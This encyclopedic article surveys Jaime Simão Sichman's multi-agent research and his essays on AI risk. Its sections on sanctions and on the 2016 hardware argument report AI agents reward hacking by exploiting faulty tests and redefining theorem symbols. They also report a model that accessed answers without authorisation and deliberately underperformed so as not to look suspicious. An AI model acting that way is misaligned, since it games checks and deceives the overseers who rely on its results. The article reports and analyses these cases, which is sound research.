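# Jaime Simão Sichman on multi-agent systems, AI ethics and Brazil's AI strategy

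## Background and early work on dependence between agents, to 2001

Jaime Simão Sichman is a Brazilian computer engineer and a full professor at the Escola Politécnica, the engineering school of the University of São Paulo (USP). He works on multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how several autonomous programs can act in the same environment. He has also written for the Brazilian public about what AI is and the risks it poses.

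According to his own page, *Jaime Simão Sichman*, he graduated in electrical engineering from the same school in 1984 and worked for engineering companies until 1989, on projects such as a simulator for the navy ministry and an emulator for the São Paulo subway. He joined USP in 1988 and completed a master's degree there in 1991. From September 1991 to October 1995 he was a doctoral student in Yves Demazeau's research group in Grenoble, and he spent periods in Rome with Cristiano Castelfranchi's team at the psychology institute of Italy's national research council. The Institut National Polytechnique de Grenoble awarded him the doctorate in 1995 for a thesis on social reasoning in agents. The São Paulo research foundation FAPESP funded his doctoral studies. Its profile, *Jaime Simão Sichman*, lists him among the first students to receive a European label on the degree, because he did part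 of the research in Italy. USP made him an associate professor in 2003. An essay from early 2021 already gives his rank as full professor, and the school formally welcomed him and six others to that rank in December 2021 with the *Saudação aos novos professores titulares*.

In *Inteligência Artificial e sociedade*, Sichman (2021) uses the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's definition of an agent as a self-contained computer system, situated in some environment, that can act there flexibly and on its own to meet its goals. A multi-agent system has several agents interacting in a shared environment. Sichman gives the example of driverless cars, each of which may find the best route for its own passenger but must also coordinate with the others to avoid crashing.

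A multi-agent system is open when agents may enter or leave at any moment and nothing controls the whole. Nobody can decide in advance which agent will do what for which other, so the agents have to form temporary organisations, called coalitions, while the system is running. In his early work, Sichman studied how they might do this.

### Autonomy and self-sufficiency

On page 50 of the thesis, Sichman distinguished four senses in which an agent can be autonomous. An agent is autonomous with respect to design if it exists whether or not other agents do. It is autonomous with respect to its environment, the usual sense in mobile robotics, if it works in surroundings that it perceives imperfectly and that change for reasons outside its control. It is autonomous with respect to its goals if it can reach them without help, so that it cooperates only when cooperation would improve its results.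 It is autonomous with respect to its motivations if it decides for itself whether to cooperate and whether to take on another agent's goal.

The word "autonomous" can mislead in the early papers, because their formal definitions apply it to any agent that can carry out a plan unaided. Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that they use it as a synonym for self-sufficiency. Motivational autonomy appears in the same papers as the principle that agents need not be benevolent. An agent may be unable to reach its goal alone and still be free to refuse every request for help, and a theory of coalitions is needed only because agents can be both dependent and free to refuse. From here on, "self-sufficient" refers to the narrow sense of autonomy.

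### Dependence and power

Much work on interacting agents borrowed from game theory, where the presence of others mainly limits what each agent can achieve and the problem is to keep agents from interfering with each other. *DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) starts instead from the premise that agents have complementary skills, so the presence of others can expand what an agent can achieve.

The theory behind this came from Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, his colleague in Rome, who drew on social psychology. It explains why an autonomous agent would enter into social interaction and how it gets others to adopt its goals. An agent interacts because it depends on others, where one agent depends on another if the second can help or prevent the first from reaching a goal. It gets others to adopt its goals through power, which ag2 has over ag1 if ag1 depends on ag2.

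Two agents can also depend on each other. Their dependence is mutual if they need each other for the same goal, and reciprocal if they need each other for different goals. The theory predicts cooperation in the first case and an exchange of favours in the second. These relations are objective, in that they hold whether or not the agents are aware of them, but they explain behaviour only once an agent represents them internally.

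Sichman wanted a model that would run on a computer, but the existing formal model described an agent only by its goals, its actions and the resources it controls. Sichman and Demazeau added plans, each a sequence of actions with the resources they use, because a program needs a plan to compute whose help a goal requires. They also defined dependence on an action separately from dependence on a resource. Suppose someone needs a word translated and knows a bilingual colleague who owns a dictionary. Asking for the translation interrupts the colleague's work, while borrowing the dictionary does not. The distinction is sensible, but the rest of the model treats only actions and leaves resources for later.

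Sichman also had each agent build the whole network of dependences for itself, from its own possibly mistaken information, and revise it as other agents come and go. Earlier computer scientists had mostly used such networks as a design tool, drawn up before the system ran. Sichman first published the mechanism in 1994, in *A social reasoning mechanism based on dependence networks*.

### How an agent chooses a partner

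Four principles govern the agents:

- Non-benevolence: no agent has to help another, and each decides for itself.
- Sincerity: agents never deliberately give false information.
- Self-knowledge: an agent's information about itself is complete and correct, though its beliefs about others may not be.
- Consistency: an agent that detects a contradiction in its beliefs about others revises them.

A "belief" here is an entry in a table that lists each known agent's goals, actions, resources and plans.

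An agent first works out its goal situation for a given goal. It may not have the goal, or it may have the goal but no plan for achieving it. If it has plans, it is self-sufficient when it can perform every action in at least one of them, and dependent when all of them need another agent.

A dependent agent then looks for another agent it depends on. Agent i depends on agent j for goal g, according to the plans of agent k, when three conditions hold. First, i has the goal g. Second, k has at least one plan for g, but none that i could carry out alone. Third, at least one of k's plans for g contains an action that i cannot perform and j can.

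The extra agent k looks like pedantry, but it does most of the work. By setting k to itself, i reasons from its own plans. By setting k to j, it simulates what its prospective partner would conclude. If MD(i, j, g, k) means that i and j depend on each other for g according to k's plans, then the best case for cooperation is

MD(i, j, g, i) and MD(i, j, g, j).

Sichman calls this a "mutually believed" mutual dependence, although i does both halves of the calculation itself. If only the first half holds, the dependence is "locally believed", meaning that i sees that the two need each other but expects that j does not see it. Applying the same test to reciprocal dependence and adding the one-sided cases gives six dependence situations.

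| Dependence situation | What agent i concludes about agent j |
|---|---|
| Independence (IND) | i needs help with the goal, but not from j |
| Unilateral dependence (UD) | i needs j, and j does not need i for anything |
| Locally believed reciprocal dependence (LBRD) | Each needs the other for a different goal, by i's plans only |
| Mutually believed reciprocal dependence (MBRD) | Each needs the other for a different goal, by j's plans as well |
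| Locally believed mutual dependence (LBMD) | Both need each other for the same goal, by i's plans only |
| Mutually believed mutual dependence (MBMD) | Both need each other for the same goal, by j's plans as well |

Sichman and Demazeau rank the candidates by two criteria. They prefer mutual to reciprocal dependence because in an exchange one agent has to act first and may get nothing back, a risk that partners with the same goal do not face. They prefer mutually believed to locally believed dependence because i does not then have to send messages to persuade j. MBMD therefore ranks highest, LBRD ranks below both MBRD and LBMD, and UD comes last. MBRD and LBMD are not ranked against each other because each is better on one criterion. Sichman and Demazeau argue for this ranking but do not measure how often each kind of proposal succeeds.

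The agent that receives a proposal does its own check before answering. If the proposer has a false belief about the receiver, the receiver refuses and reports the error. It also refuses if it does not have the offered goal or can achieve that goal alone. If it has the goal but no plan, it accepts because the proposal supplies one. If it depends on others for the goal, it accepts only when the proposer is among the partners it would have chosen.

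### The research laboratory

Sichman built two programs on this mechanism. DEPNET simulates very small societies, and DEPINT is an open multi-agent system. The 1998 paper demonstrates DEPINT using an imaginary research laboratory with up to five members.

The central agent is ag5, a specialist in multi-agent systems who does not know the typesetting language LaTeX. It has three goals: reviewing a paper on object-oriented programming (importance 10), writing a paper on multi-agent systems (20), and writing one that joins multi-agent systems to social simulation (30). It first chooses the most important goal that is currently achievable, then the lowest-cost feasible plan for that goal, and only then looks for partners. A goal is achievable if it has a plan in which every action can be performed by at least one agent now present.

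When ag5 is alone, it cannot complete either paper because it cannot process LaTeX. It chooses the review, its least important goal, which it can complete without a partner.

Then ag6, a telecommunications expert, and ag7, a signal-processing researcher, arrive, both fluent in LaTeX. The paper worth 20 is now achievable, so ag5 switches to it. But ag5 can't help with any of the newcomers' goals, so its dependence on each is unilateral. It sends a proposal to ag6 and then to ag7, and both refuse because it offers nothing in return. With no other partners or plans to try, ag5 gives up the goal and goes back to its review. The notion of an achievable goal is thus a weak one, since it requires only that some agent in the society have the needed skill, whether or not that agent is willing to help.

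(Between themselves, ag6 and ag7 are better placed. Each wants to review a paper in the other's specialty, a mutually believed reciprocal dependence, and Sichman expects them to trade.)

Next to arrive is ag8, a young researcher who knows LaTeX and wants to write the same multi-agent paper as ag5, but has no plan for it. Under ag5's plan, the two need each other because ag5 can write the section and ag8 can typeset it. The dependence is locally believed, since ag8 has no plan from which to infer it, but it still ranks above the unilateral dependence on ag6 and ag7. ag5 proposes working together, and ag8 accepts because it has the goal but no plan.

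In the last run, ag6, ag7 and ag8 leave and ag9 enters. ag9 is a social-simulation researcher who wants to write the joint paper worth 30 but does not know how. The program's user now gives ag5 two false beliefs, that ag9 can write the social-simulation section and that it can process LaTeX. The most important goal now looks achievable to ag5, so it sends ag9 a proposal. ag9 refuses because it cannot write the section, and sends ag5 a correction.

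ag5 must then choose between its earlier inference and the message. The rule ranks sources by topic: on the subject of ag9 the best source is ag9 itself, followed by ag5's own inference, then its own perception, and last what third parties report. So the false entry goes, and ag5 eventually returns to its review once more. The printed exchange removes only one of the two errors, and nothing in it touches the belief about LaTeX.

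Sichman is interested here in how agents' beliefs and actions affect each other. Agents approach each other because of what they believe, and they learn that a belief was wrong when an approach fails. He and Demazeau had already formalized this in logic in *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency* (1995). If one agent infers a mutually believed mutual dependence and its partner does not, at least one of them has incomplete or incorrect beliefs about the other.

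### What the runs leave open

DEPINT is a demonstration program that relies on its user to direct the agents. The user decides which agents take the initiative and types in whatever an agent is supposed to have perceived or inferred, including the mistakes that the last run corrects. Coalitions have at most two members, although Sichman describes the extension to more as easy, and the program does not handle competing proposals. The runs show that the mechanism does what its definitions require on one example chosen to display it, but not that agents with the mechanism do better than agents without it.

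Sichman made one comparative claim, about the contract net, an older protocol in which an agent that needs help announces the task and others bid for it. He expected his agents to send fewer messages overall because they broadcast their abilities once, on arrival, and then approach only likely partners. That is plausible where agents stay for a while and ask for help often. Where they come and go quickly, the introductions could cancel out the reduction, and the 1998 paper has no message counts to settle the question. He addressed the comparison separately in a 2000 conference paper with Márcia Ito.

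The most serious objection is to the assumption that agents are sincere. New agents constantly enter an open system, and they have an obvious reason to overstate their skills, since they gain power over any agents that come to depend on them. The rule for revising beliefs would make this easy because it treats each agent as the best authority on itself. Sichman proposed dropping the sincerity assumption to study manipulation and cheating, and acknowledged that the revision rule would then have to change.

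Later work from the Rome institute supplies part of the missing theory. In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that trusting a partner means believing it is both able and willing to do the task. An agent that believes it depends on a partner already believes the partner is able, but Sichman's agents had to guess at the partner's willingness from the dependence situation. Falcone and Castelfranchi keep that link, since a partner who needs something in return has a motive to deliver, but they add that the partner must also trust the first agent to keep its side of the bargain. They also list ways an agent can manipulate these beliefs to its advantage, including deceptions such as leading another agent to think that it has lost one of its own abilities, or that rival helpers are less capable than they are.

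*Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies* (2023), by Falcone and Sapienza, describes a simulation of six agents, three labelled human and three artificial, in a world of 32 blocks. Each agent owned five blocks and had the same goal, a stack of two blue blocks plus two light blocks on the table, for a maximum score of 6. The "human" agents could move only cylinders and cones, and the artificial ones could move only cubes and spheres, so the two groups needed each other. Agents posted requests on a shared blackboard and exchanged help when each could do something for the other.

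Every agent had a competence between 0 and 1, which was its chance of completing a task. The other agents estimated this competence as (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2), and each refused to deal with any agent whose estimate was below its own threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Falcone and Sapienza averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

The least choosy agents did best. In the first experiment, where agents approached acceptable partners in order of trust, those with a threshold of 0.25 averaged 1.39 points, against 1.35 at 0.5 and 1.27 at 0.75. Only 53% of the tasks they delegated succeeded, compared with 76% for the strictest group. But they delegated 32% of their tasks, while the strictest group delegated 6%, and the only penalty for a failed attempt was lost time.

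Falcone and Sapienza then let each agent use a dependence only once and made it pick at random among acceptable partners. The strictest agents now scored slightly higher than the least choosy, instead of lower, with 1.25 points against 1.21. A third experiment kept those restrictions and fixed competence at 0.4 for half the agents and 0.9 for the other half. The strictest agents scored 1.57 and the least choosy 1.55.

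This is decent evidence for the intuition behind Sichman's model, that knowing who needs whom is very useful when help is scarce. It doesn't test sincerity, because Falcone and Sapienza assume that no agent is malicious. "Trust" in their experiments therefore measures only competence, and agents declare their goals truthfully on the blackboard. Testing sincerity would require agents that lie about what they can do, in a world where agents lose something when a coalition fails. Sichman and Luis Nardin later came closer to such a test in *A Study of the Influence of Trust in Coalition Formation*, where they simulate coalitions among agents that may be selfish or unreliable, which is not the same as lying.

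## Organisations, simulations and sanctions for agents, 1998 to 2020

A coalition formed on the spot serves the agents that need each other, but it does little for a designer who builds a system for an overall purpose and has to fill it with agents that may refuse any request. Removing their freedom to refuse would solve this problem but also remove the reason for using autonomous agents. From the late 1990s, Sichman worked with colleagues in Brazil and France on a compromise in which the designer writes an explicit description of roles, shared goals and duties, called an organisation, and the agents that join accept a part in it.

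### MOISE and MOISE+

Mahdi Hannoun, Olivier Boissier, Sichman and Claudette Sayettat published MOISE, the "Model of Organisation for multI-agent SystEms", in 2000. It covered what a role requires of an agent, how roles relate and how they combine into larger structures. It had no explicit plan for the group as a whole, and it tied the structure too closely to how the system worked. In *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) extended MOISE into MOISE+, which describes structure, functioning and duties separately.

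They argue that a system needs both structure and plans. Members of an organisation that has only roles must work out a joint plan every time they act together, while those in one that has only plans have no guidance when none of the plans can be carried out. Their example is a football team, which has both positions and rehearsed plays.

The structural part defines roles, which are sets of constraints that an agent accepts when it joins a group. Roles can inherit from each other, so an attacker has the properties of a player. Links between roles come in three strengths: acquaintance (an agent may keep information about another), communication and authority. Authority implies communication, which implies acquaintance. An agent may hold two roles at once only if the designer has declared them compatible. Each group also has minimum and maximum numbers for its parts, and it is "well formed"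 when it meets them. The football team needs one or two coaches, exactly one leader, one defence and one attack.

The functional part is a tree of goals. Each goal breaks down into sub-goals that agents must reach in sequence, may pursue in parallel, or may choose between. A plan can have a success rate, such as 0.85, which the system updates from experience. The designer groups goals into missions, and an agent that commits to a mission commits to every goal in it.

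The third part, the duties, connects the other two with statements of two kinds:

- per(ρ, m, t): an agent in role ρ may commit to mission m during the periods t.
- obl(ρ, m, t): an agent in role ρ ought to commit to mission m during the periods t.

Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, and a more specific role inherits the duties of the general one. In the football example, the goalkeeper is permitted to start a particular attacking play, and once it does, the backs, midfielders and attackers are obliged to take part. Hübner and colleagues point out that this gives the agent that starts a scheme a kind of power over the others. This power comes from the rules, whereas in Sichman's earlier dependence theory an agent had power because others lacked its skills.

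### A group writing a paper

A smaller example recurs in most of the MOISE+ literature. In the *Moise tutorial* version, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2010) name three agents after themselves and have them write a paper together, with Jaime as editor and Jomi and Olivier as writers.

| Role | Mission | Agents needed on the mission | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor (exactly 1) | Title, abstract, section titles, conclusion | Exactly 1 | May commit |
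| Writer (1 to 5) | Write the sections | 1 to 5 | Must commit within a day |
| Writer (1 to 5) | Compile the references | Exactly 1 | Must commit within a day |

The goal tree sets the order of work. At first only the title can be written, so only Jaime has work. The abstract and the section titles come next, and then both writers fill in the sections. Finally, Jaime writes the conclusion while Olivier compiles the references.

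Every writer is obliged to take on the references mission, which has room for only one agent. The tutorial resolves this by requiring an agent to commit to a mission only if the agent holds the relevant role, its group is responsible for the scheme, the role carries the obligation, and the mission still has fewer agents than its minimum. The editor has no obligation, so if the agent Jaime decides not to manage the paper, it breaks no rule and the paper isn't written.

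The documentation for Moise includes a version for JaCaMo, a platform that combines tools for programming agents, their shared environment and their organisation. Bob is now the editor, and Alice and Carol are the writers. Carol's program commits to writing sections and prints a message that it is ignoring any other obligation. This has little effect, because Alice takes on the references and, under the tutorial's rule, Carol's duty lapses.

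It would matter more if Alice refused too, because the references mission would then be one agent short and the scheme would not be well formed. Under the tutorial's algorithm, no goal in such a scheme becomes available, so even the title would have to wait. The platform also signals when a deadline passes with an obligation unfulfilled, but none of the three agents' programs reacts to that signal, so Carol could ignore her duty without penalty. The 2002 paper explicitly excluded the question of how an agent would or would not follow the organisation's norms.

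### Who decides, and how much

In *Organisation Oriented Programming with Moise+ at the system and agent levels*, Hübner (2009) distinguishes "regimented" norms, which the system makes impossible to break, from "enforced" norms, which agents can break at the risk of a sanction. The limits on roles are regimented, so a sixth writer cannot join, but Carol can break the norm that obliges her to commit to a mission.

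Hübner also criticised his group's earlier software for giving the infrastructure too much power. A central manager kept track of the organisation and decided what to do about violations. The later design uses shared software objects that agents can inspect. These objects block violations of regimented rules and detect violations of the others, and the agents decide on sanctions.

Either a human designer or the agents may create the organisation. The agents can store plans that worked, much as a company keeps a manual of procedures. *Organisation Oriented Programming of MAS* (2009) also lists changing the specification as something agents may do while the system runs, along with entering, leaving and disobeying. Separating the three parts makes such changes easier, since a new plan requires new duties but no new roles. In 2002 this was mainly a hope. Hübner and colleagues acknowledged that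 an organisation makes a system less flexible and that rules suited to one environment may not suit the next, and they left reorganisation to future work.

A designer must also decide how finely to divide the goals. A tree that stops at "write the sections" lets the writers plan the work, while one that lists every paragraph leaves them only to carry it out. Sichman calls the freedom to plan one's own work planning autonomy. In a 2021 essay he explains it through a professor who gives a new student detailed instructions for an experiment and, after several successes, lets the student plan the next one. He cites a 2020 paper he wrote with Maia for an example with artificial agents. The professor example suggests that agents earn planning autonomy through their record, an idea he takes from Falcone and Castelfranchi's work on trust. MOISE+ as published in 2002 has no such adjustment. It attaches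 duties to roles, so a novice and a veteran writer have the same ones.

### Organisations of language models

Moise is still available, now as part of JaCaMo, and researchers have applied its ideas to newer kinds of AI. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies MOISE+ to agents that learn by trial and error. The user defines the roles and missions and assigns agents to roles, and this specification constrains what the agents do during training. Originally, agents were already programmed when they joined an organisation, and they chose whether to comply.

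MOISE+ has influenced work on language models less directly. *Agentic University* (2026) describes a system of teaching agents and cites MOISE+ as a precedent for connecting roles to shared goals and obligations. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines an organisation by its roles, the model behind each role, how the agents coordinate and who is responsible for what. It separates these from the protocol the team follows, so that a user can change either without rewriting the other. This reasoning is very close to that behind MOISE+.

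Human organisations have roles partly because people have limited skills. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues that giving a language model a role copies this limitation for no reason, and recommends giving the agents a mission and a good protocol instead. Among capable models, the choice of protocol explained 44% of the variation in quality, while going from 64 agents to 256 brought no detectable improvement at 4.6 times the cost.

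This is a good argument against roles as job descriptions, but a weaker one against roles as MOISE+ defines them, which also specify who has authority over whom and who must take on a task that nobody is doing. Agents that belong to different owners probably need roles of this kind, though a team of copies of one model, all working for the same user, may not.

### Sanctions

If agents can break norms, a multi-agent system needs a way to respond to violations. An early extension of MOISE+, *Multi-Agent Organizational Model for eContracting*, added sanctions for use in electronic contracts. Luis Nardin, Sichman and colleagues took a more general approach in 2016, classifying sanctions and modelling the process by which agents apply them.

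Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, summarise the process model. A sanction in this sense is a positive or negative reaction to compliance with a norm or to a violation of it, so a reward counts too. The model keeps two stores of information. "De Jure" holds the norms and the sanctions attached to them, and "De Facto" holds the history of past sanctions and their results. Five capabilities use these stores:

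1. The detector notices an action that some norm regulates.
2. The evaluator judges whether the action complies, then consults the history to decide which sanction to apply, if any.
3. The executor applies it.
4. The controller watches whether the sanction has worked.
5. The legislator revises the norms and sanctions in light of the record.

A single authority can do all this, but so can ordinary agents supervising each other or an agent supervising itself. In Carol's case, the detector would register the ignored duty. The evaluator might then let it pass because Alice already had the references, or decide on a penalty if Carol had done the same on the last three papers. The last two steps are the most valuable part of the model, since a system with only the first three would keep applying a useless punishment indefinitely.

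Yan and colleagues turned part of this into a programming language by adding sanctions to JaCaMo's norm language, which could previously express a sanction only as another obligation. In their example, Alice has three seconds to reach a goal. She fails, and since she is not in an emergency, the system creates a fine of 20. A second norm gives Bob two seconds to collect 200, the fine multiplied by a surcharge of 10. If Bob fails, the sanction is his removal from the system. They separate sanctions from norms because Alice would have broken the norm even in an emergency, but whether she deserves a fine depends on the circumstances.

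All of this assumes that agents respond to sanctions. Vaid (2026) provides some evidence about language-model agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models. The agents solved programming problems, some with a faulty automated test. Their instructions prohibited getting around the test and allowed them to report it, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026). In one experiment, teams of 4 and 16 agents worked for three rounds, and after each round the software added every submission to a shared record, marked as accepted or rejected.

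In one team experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. In another experiment, a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated. Because the experiments were separate, the gap between 94% and 34% does not measure the effect of rejection.

This suggests that refusing to reward a cheat will not stop it from spreading. One plausible explanation is that other agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt in a shared record. But rejection is about the mildest sanction possible. The agent loses credit for one submission but is not fined, stripped of its role or excluded from the group, so the result leaves open whether heavier sanctions would work. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials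 in which it saw an accepted cheat, Newsroom America reports. In networks of 256 agents, warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread. Such warnings are a form of the mutual supervision that the 2016 model allows for.

Supervision, however, needs a way to act on what it finds. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents proving mathematical theorems. One agent discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. According to the technology site tbreak, the swarm then "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned others, filed complaints or refused to take part, but they could not stop the cheating because they had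 no enforcement tools. In the process model's terms, the swarm had many detectors and evaluators but no executor.

### Simulating societies of agents

Vaid's method of putting agents together under controlled conditions and observing them has a long history in agent-based social simulation. Researchers in this field write a program for each member of an artificial society, let the members interact, and study the result. Sichman, Nigel Gilbert and Rosaria Conte edited the proceedings of the first workshop in the multi-agent-based simulation (MABS) series, held in 1998.

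In *Agent-Based Social Simulation with Coalitions in Social Reasoning*, David, Sichman and Coelho (2001) simulated airlines to study how an agent should choose partners when a plan needs several of them. DEPINT did not allow this because its coalitions had only two members. Each airline has goals (routes it wants to offer, each with an importance), actions (flights it operates, each with a cost) and plans (routes with stops). An airline ranks possible partners by dependence situation, as in Sichman's earlier work. It breaks ties first by "dependence strength", which measures how much the partner needs what the airline can offer, and then by the cost of the partner's flight.

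To calculate dependence strength, the airline takes each flight it could offer and computes

strength of a flight = Σ (plans for the goal that use the flight × importance of the goal) / cost of the flight,

where the sum runs over the partner's goals. It then adds up the results for all its flights. For example, the airline Ba wants a London–Algiers route of importance 90, and for this it needs a Paris–Algiers flight that costs the airline Af 22. Ba's dependence strength on Af is 90/22, or about 4.1.

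In the first run, Af wants to offer Paris–Sydney. Its only feasible plan goes through Lisbon, Macau and Hong Kong and needs flights from two other airlines, Tp and Au. Judged by Af's own plans, neither airline needs anything from Af, so both dependences are unilateral. Judged by Tp's plans, however, Tp needs Af's Paris–Moscow flight. Af offers the flight and Tp accepts. Au needs nothing Af can offer and refuses, so Af has to cancel the deal with Tp as well. The earlier classification put both dependences in the same category, although only Tp had a reason to cooperate.

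Tp and Au then leave and four new airlines arrive. Af now plans to fly through London and Hong Kong. Only Ba can provide the London–Hong Kong leg, but all four can fly from Hong Kong to Sydney. Af chooses Ai1 for that leg because their dependence is reciprocal, even though Tw would do it at a cost of 103 instead of 113. Ai1 and Ba both accept, which makes a coalition of three.

If Af had put dependence strength first, it would have chosen Tw, which scores 95.4 in the printed output against 17.2 for Ai1. David and colleagues conclude that their experiments cannot determine which criterion should come first. The conflict looks smaller when the scores are recalculated from the importances and costs given in the paper. The formula then yields about 23 for Tw and either 21 or 28 for Ai1, depending on whether plans that are not currently feasible count. The choice of criterion still matters, but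 this example is weaker evidence of that than the printed scores would make it seem.

The usual objection is that such models are hard to validate. A modeller can often adjust the rules until the program produces a familiar pattern, and very different rules may produce the same pattern, so a match with the real world proves little. The airline study uses no data from real airlines and includes no such comparison. It also assumes that every agent is sincere and has complete and correct beliefs about the others.

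David and colleagues reply by keeping the experiments small. They use almost no random variables and print each step of an agent's reasoning, so a reader can trace a choice back to the rule that caused it. They see such runs as a complement to large simulations that researchers judge by their statistics. Such runs are a good way to find out what a theory implies, and they make it possible to notice a doubtful score, but they can't establish that people or companies behave as the theory says. The objection matters less when the society under study is artificial, because the agents in the experiment can be the same programs that will run in the real system.

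## Essays on machine intelligence, risk and responsibility, 2016 to 2021

Sichman wrote most of this work for specialists, but he has also written for general readers. In 2016 he, Fabio Cozman and Claudio Pinhanez published "É possível a máquina superar o ser humano?" ("Can machines surpass human beings?") in *Jornal da USP*, the university's newspaper. Cozman and Pinhanez later became heads of C4AI, USP's Center for Artificial Intelligence. In his 2021 essay on AI and society, Sichman quoted two passages from the article and stood by both.

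### The hardware argument of 2016

In one passage, the three acknowledged AI's practical success. Search and recommendation systems learn from data, and programs that reason and make decisions control large investments on the world's stock exchanges. Other systems make diagnoses, organise documents and fly drones for peaceful and military purposes. They concluded that machines already behave in ways people usually call intelligent.

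The other passage concerns the fear that robots might wipe out humanity. The three found this hard to imagine with silicon, which they expected to remain the basis of computing for decades. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A robot able to annihilate humanity would need a computer equivalent to a human brain.
2. Such a computer would have to be at least a thousand times faster than the fastest one in 2016.
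3. In silicon, it would use as much power as hydroelectric plants produce, and it would need a skyscraper's air conditioning.
4. The computer would have to be inside the robot.
5. Silicon technology is therefore unlikely to produce such a robot.

They never state the premise about the brain, and they only imply the one about location, by asking how so much energy could be produced and dissipated "in a robot".

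As a forecast about hardware, the thousandfold figure has held up. In June 2026 TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers, put the Chinese machine LineShine first, at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion operations per second. The fastest machine at the end of 2016, Sunway TaihuLight, reached about 0.093 exaflops on the same test. That is a 24-fold increase in ten years, and at that pace a thousandfold increase would take more than another decade. (The test uses high-precision arithmetic. AI models mostly run at lower precision, where the same chips are faster.)

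The comparison with the brain is much weaker. Nobody knows how many operations per second would match a human brain. Published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, and the lowest are below TaihuLight's speed. Sichman repeated the thousandfold figure in 2021 without deriving it.

The power estimate was reasonable for its time. TaihuLight drew about 15 megawatts, so a thousand of them would need 15 gigawatts, slightly more than the capacity of the Itaipu dam on Brazil's border with Paraguay. The best large machines now do about ten times as much work per watt, but the imagined computer would still need a large power station.

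But none of this matters if the computer can be somewhere else. Language models run and act over a network from data centres, which have their own power supply and cooling. The agents that cheated on programming tests and mathematical proofs in 2026 had no bodies. A robot could also take its instructions from a data centre.

An AI system can be dangerous without having anything equivalent to a brain. A year before the *Jornal da USP* article, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) wrote in *Rise of Concerns About AI* that an autonomous system with access to large weapons or major parts of the financial markets "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". Sichman and his colleagues had listed two examples of such systems, stock-trading programs and military drones, among AI's successes.

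In fairness, the 2016 article addressed only the fear that machines would exterminate humanity. That is harder than doing great damage, because people would try to prevent it, and it would probably take wide-ranging competence. But a computer's speed does not measure its competence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Behaviour of this kind appeared well before any computer reached the speed that the 2016 article required. The article's hardware argument is therefore a poor reason for reassurance, even though its forecast of computer speeds was sound.

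### What AI is

The 2021 essay is broader and more careful. Sichman begins with the field's history of enthusiasm and disappointment, including the "AI winters" of 1975–1980 and 1987–1993, when funding became scarce. He attributes the current enthusiasm to cheap processing and memory, deep neural networks, and the huge amount of data on the internet. He also thinks some of the accompanying fears are justified.

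In Sichman's view, AI has no academic definition because it is a branch of computing that draws on many different techniques. He therefore objects to phrases like "company X's AI" and prefers "a system from company X that uses AI techniques", though he admits this is less catchy. His wording also has the advantage, which he doesn't mention, of describing a product that a company built and can answer for.

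Sichman describes AI's aims rather than defining it, following a 1991 textbook by Rich and Knight. He writes that AI develops systems for tasks that, at the moment, people do better than machines or that conventional computing cannot feasibly solve. The words "at the moment" make the first criterion unstable, since a chess program would stop meeting it once it beat every human player. The description therefore depends mainly on the second criterion.

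Sichman separates problems with exact solutions from those without. An algorithm is a finite sequence of actions that solves a problem, such as a recipe for risotto. Anyone who follows the right steps in order gets a good risotto, a correct payroll or a bridge that stands up. Planning a holiday is different, because the traveller has to work out whether to choose the flight or the hotel first, which dates are cheaper, and whether they can take time off then. A computer could in principle try every combination, but there are usually far too many.

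He illustrates this with a route through eight intermediate cities, each with direct links to ten others, and a computer that checks a thousand alternatives per second. He says such a problem could take hundreds of days to solve. His figures give about a billion routes, which the computer could check in about twelve days. His point still holds, because each extra city multiplies the work by ten, and a ninth would bring the total to almost four months.

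People handle difficult problems by generating a few possible solutions, choosing the best by some criterion, and sometimes learning from the result. Sichman presents AI as a collection of techniques for doing the same. Some use explicit knowledge and rules of inference, while others train neural networks on examples, improve solutions by imitating evolution, or calculate with probabilities.

Sichman's division between exact and inexact problems treats two different difficulties as one. The problem of finding the shortest route between two cities has an exact answer, though it may take a lot of computation to find. The question of which holiday is best has no answer until someone decides how much comfort is worth how much money. Faster computers help find the route, but someone still has to choose the criterion for the holiday, and Sichman warns about the danger of badly chosen criteria at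 the end of the essay.

### How much autonomy to grant

Sichman's thesis distinguishes four senses of autonomy, and he thinks motivational autonomy raises the most questions for current and future AI. He says people may be happy to let a robot vacuum cleaner act on its own, since nobody needs to tell it where to clean first, but a travel-booking agent should perhaps suggest options and wait for the user's confirmation before buying anything.

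The advice is sensible, but the examples don't fit the concept. A vacuum cleaner with motivational autonomy could decline to clean at all. Choosing where to start is closer to planning. The two devices differ in how serious a mistake is. A badly ordered cleaning route wastes a few minutes, while a wrong ticket can cost a lot of money and be hard to refund. For a designer, asking how serious a mistake is would be more useful than asking how autonomous a device is overall. This also agrees with a passage Sichman quotes from the AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum, who argues that autonomy depends on the task, context and environment, and that designers have to build it in deliberately.

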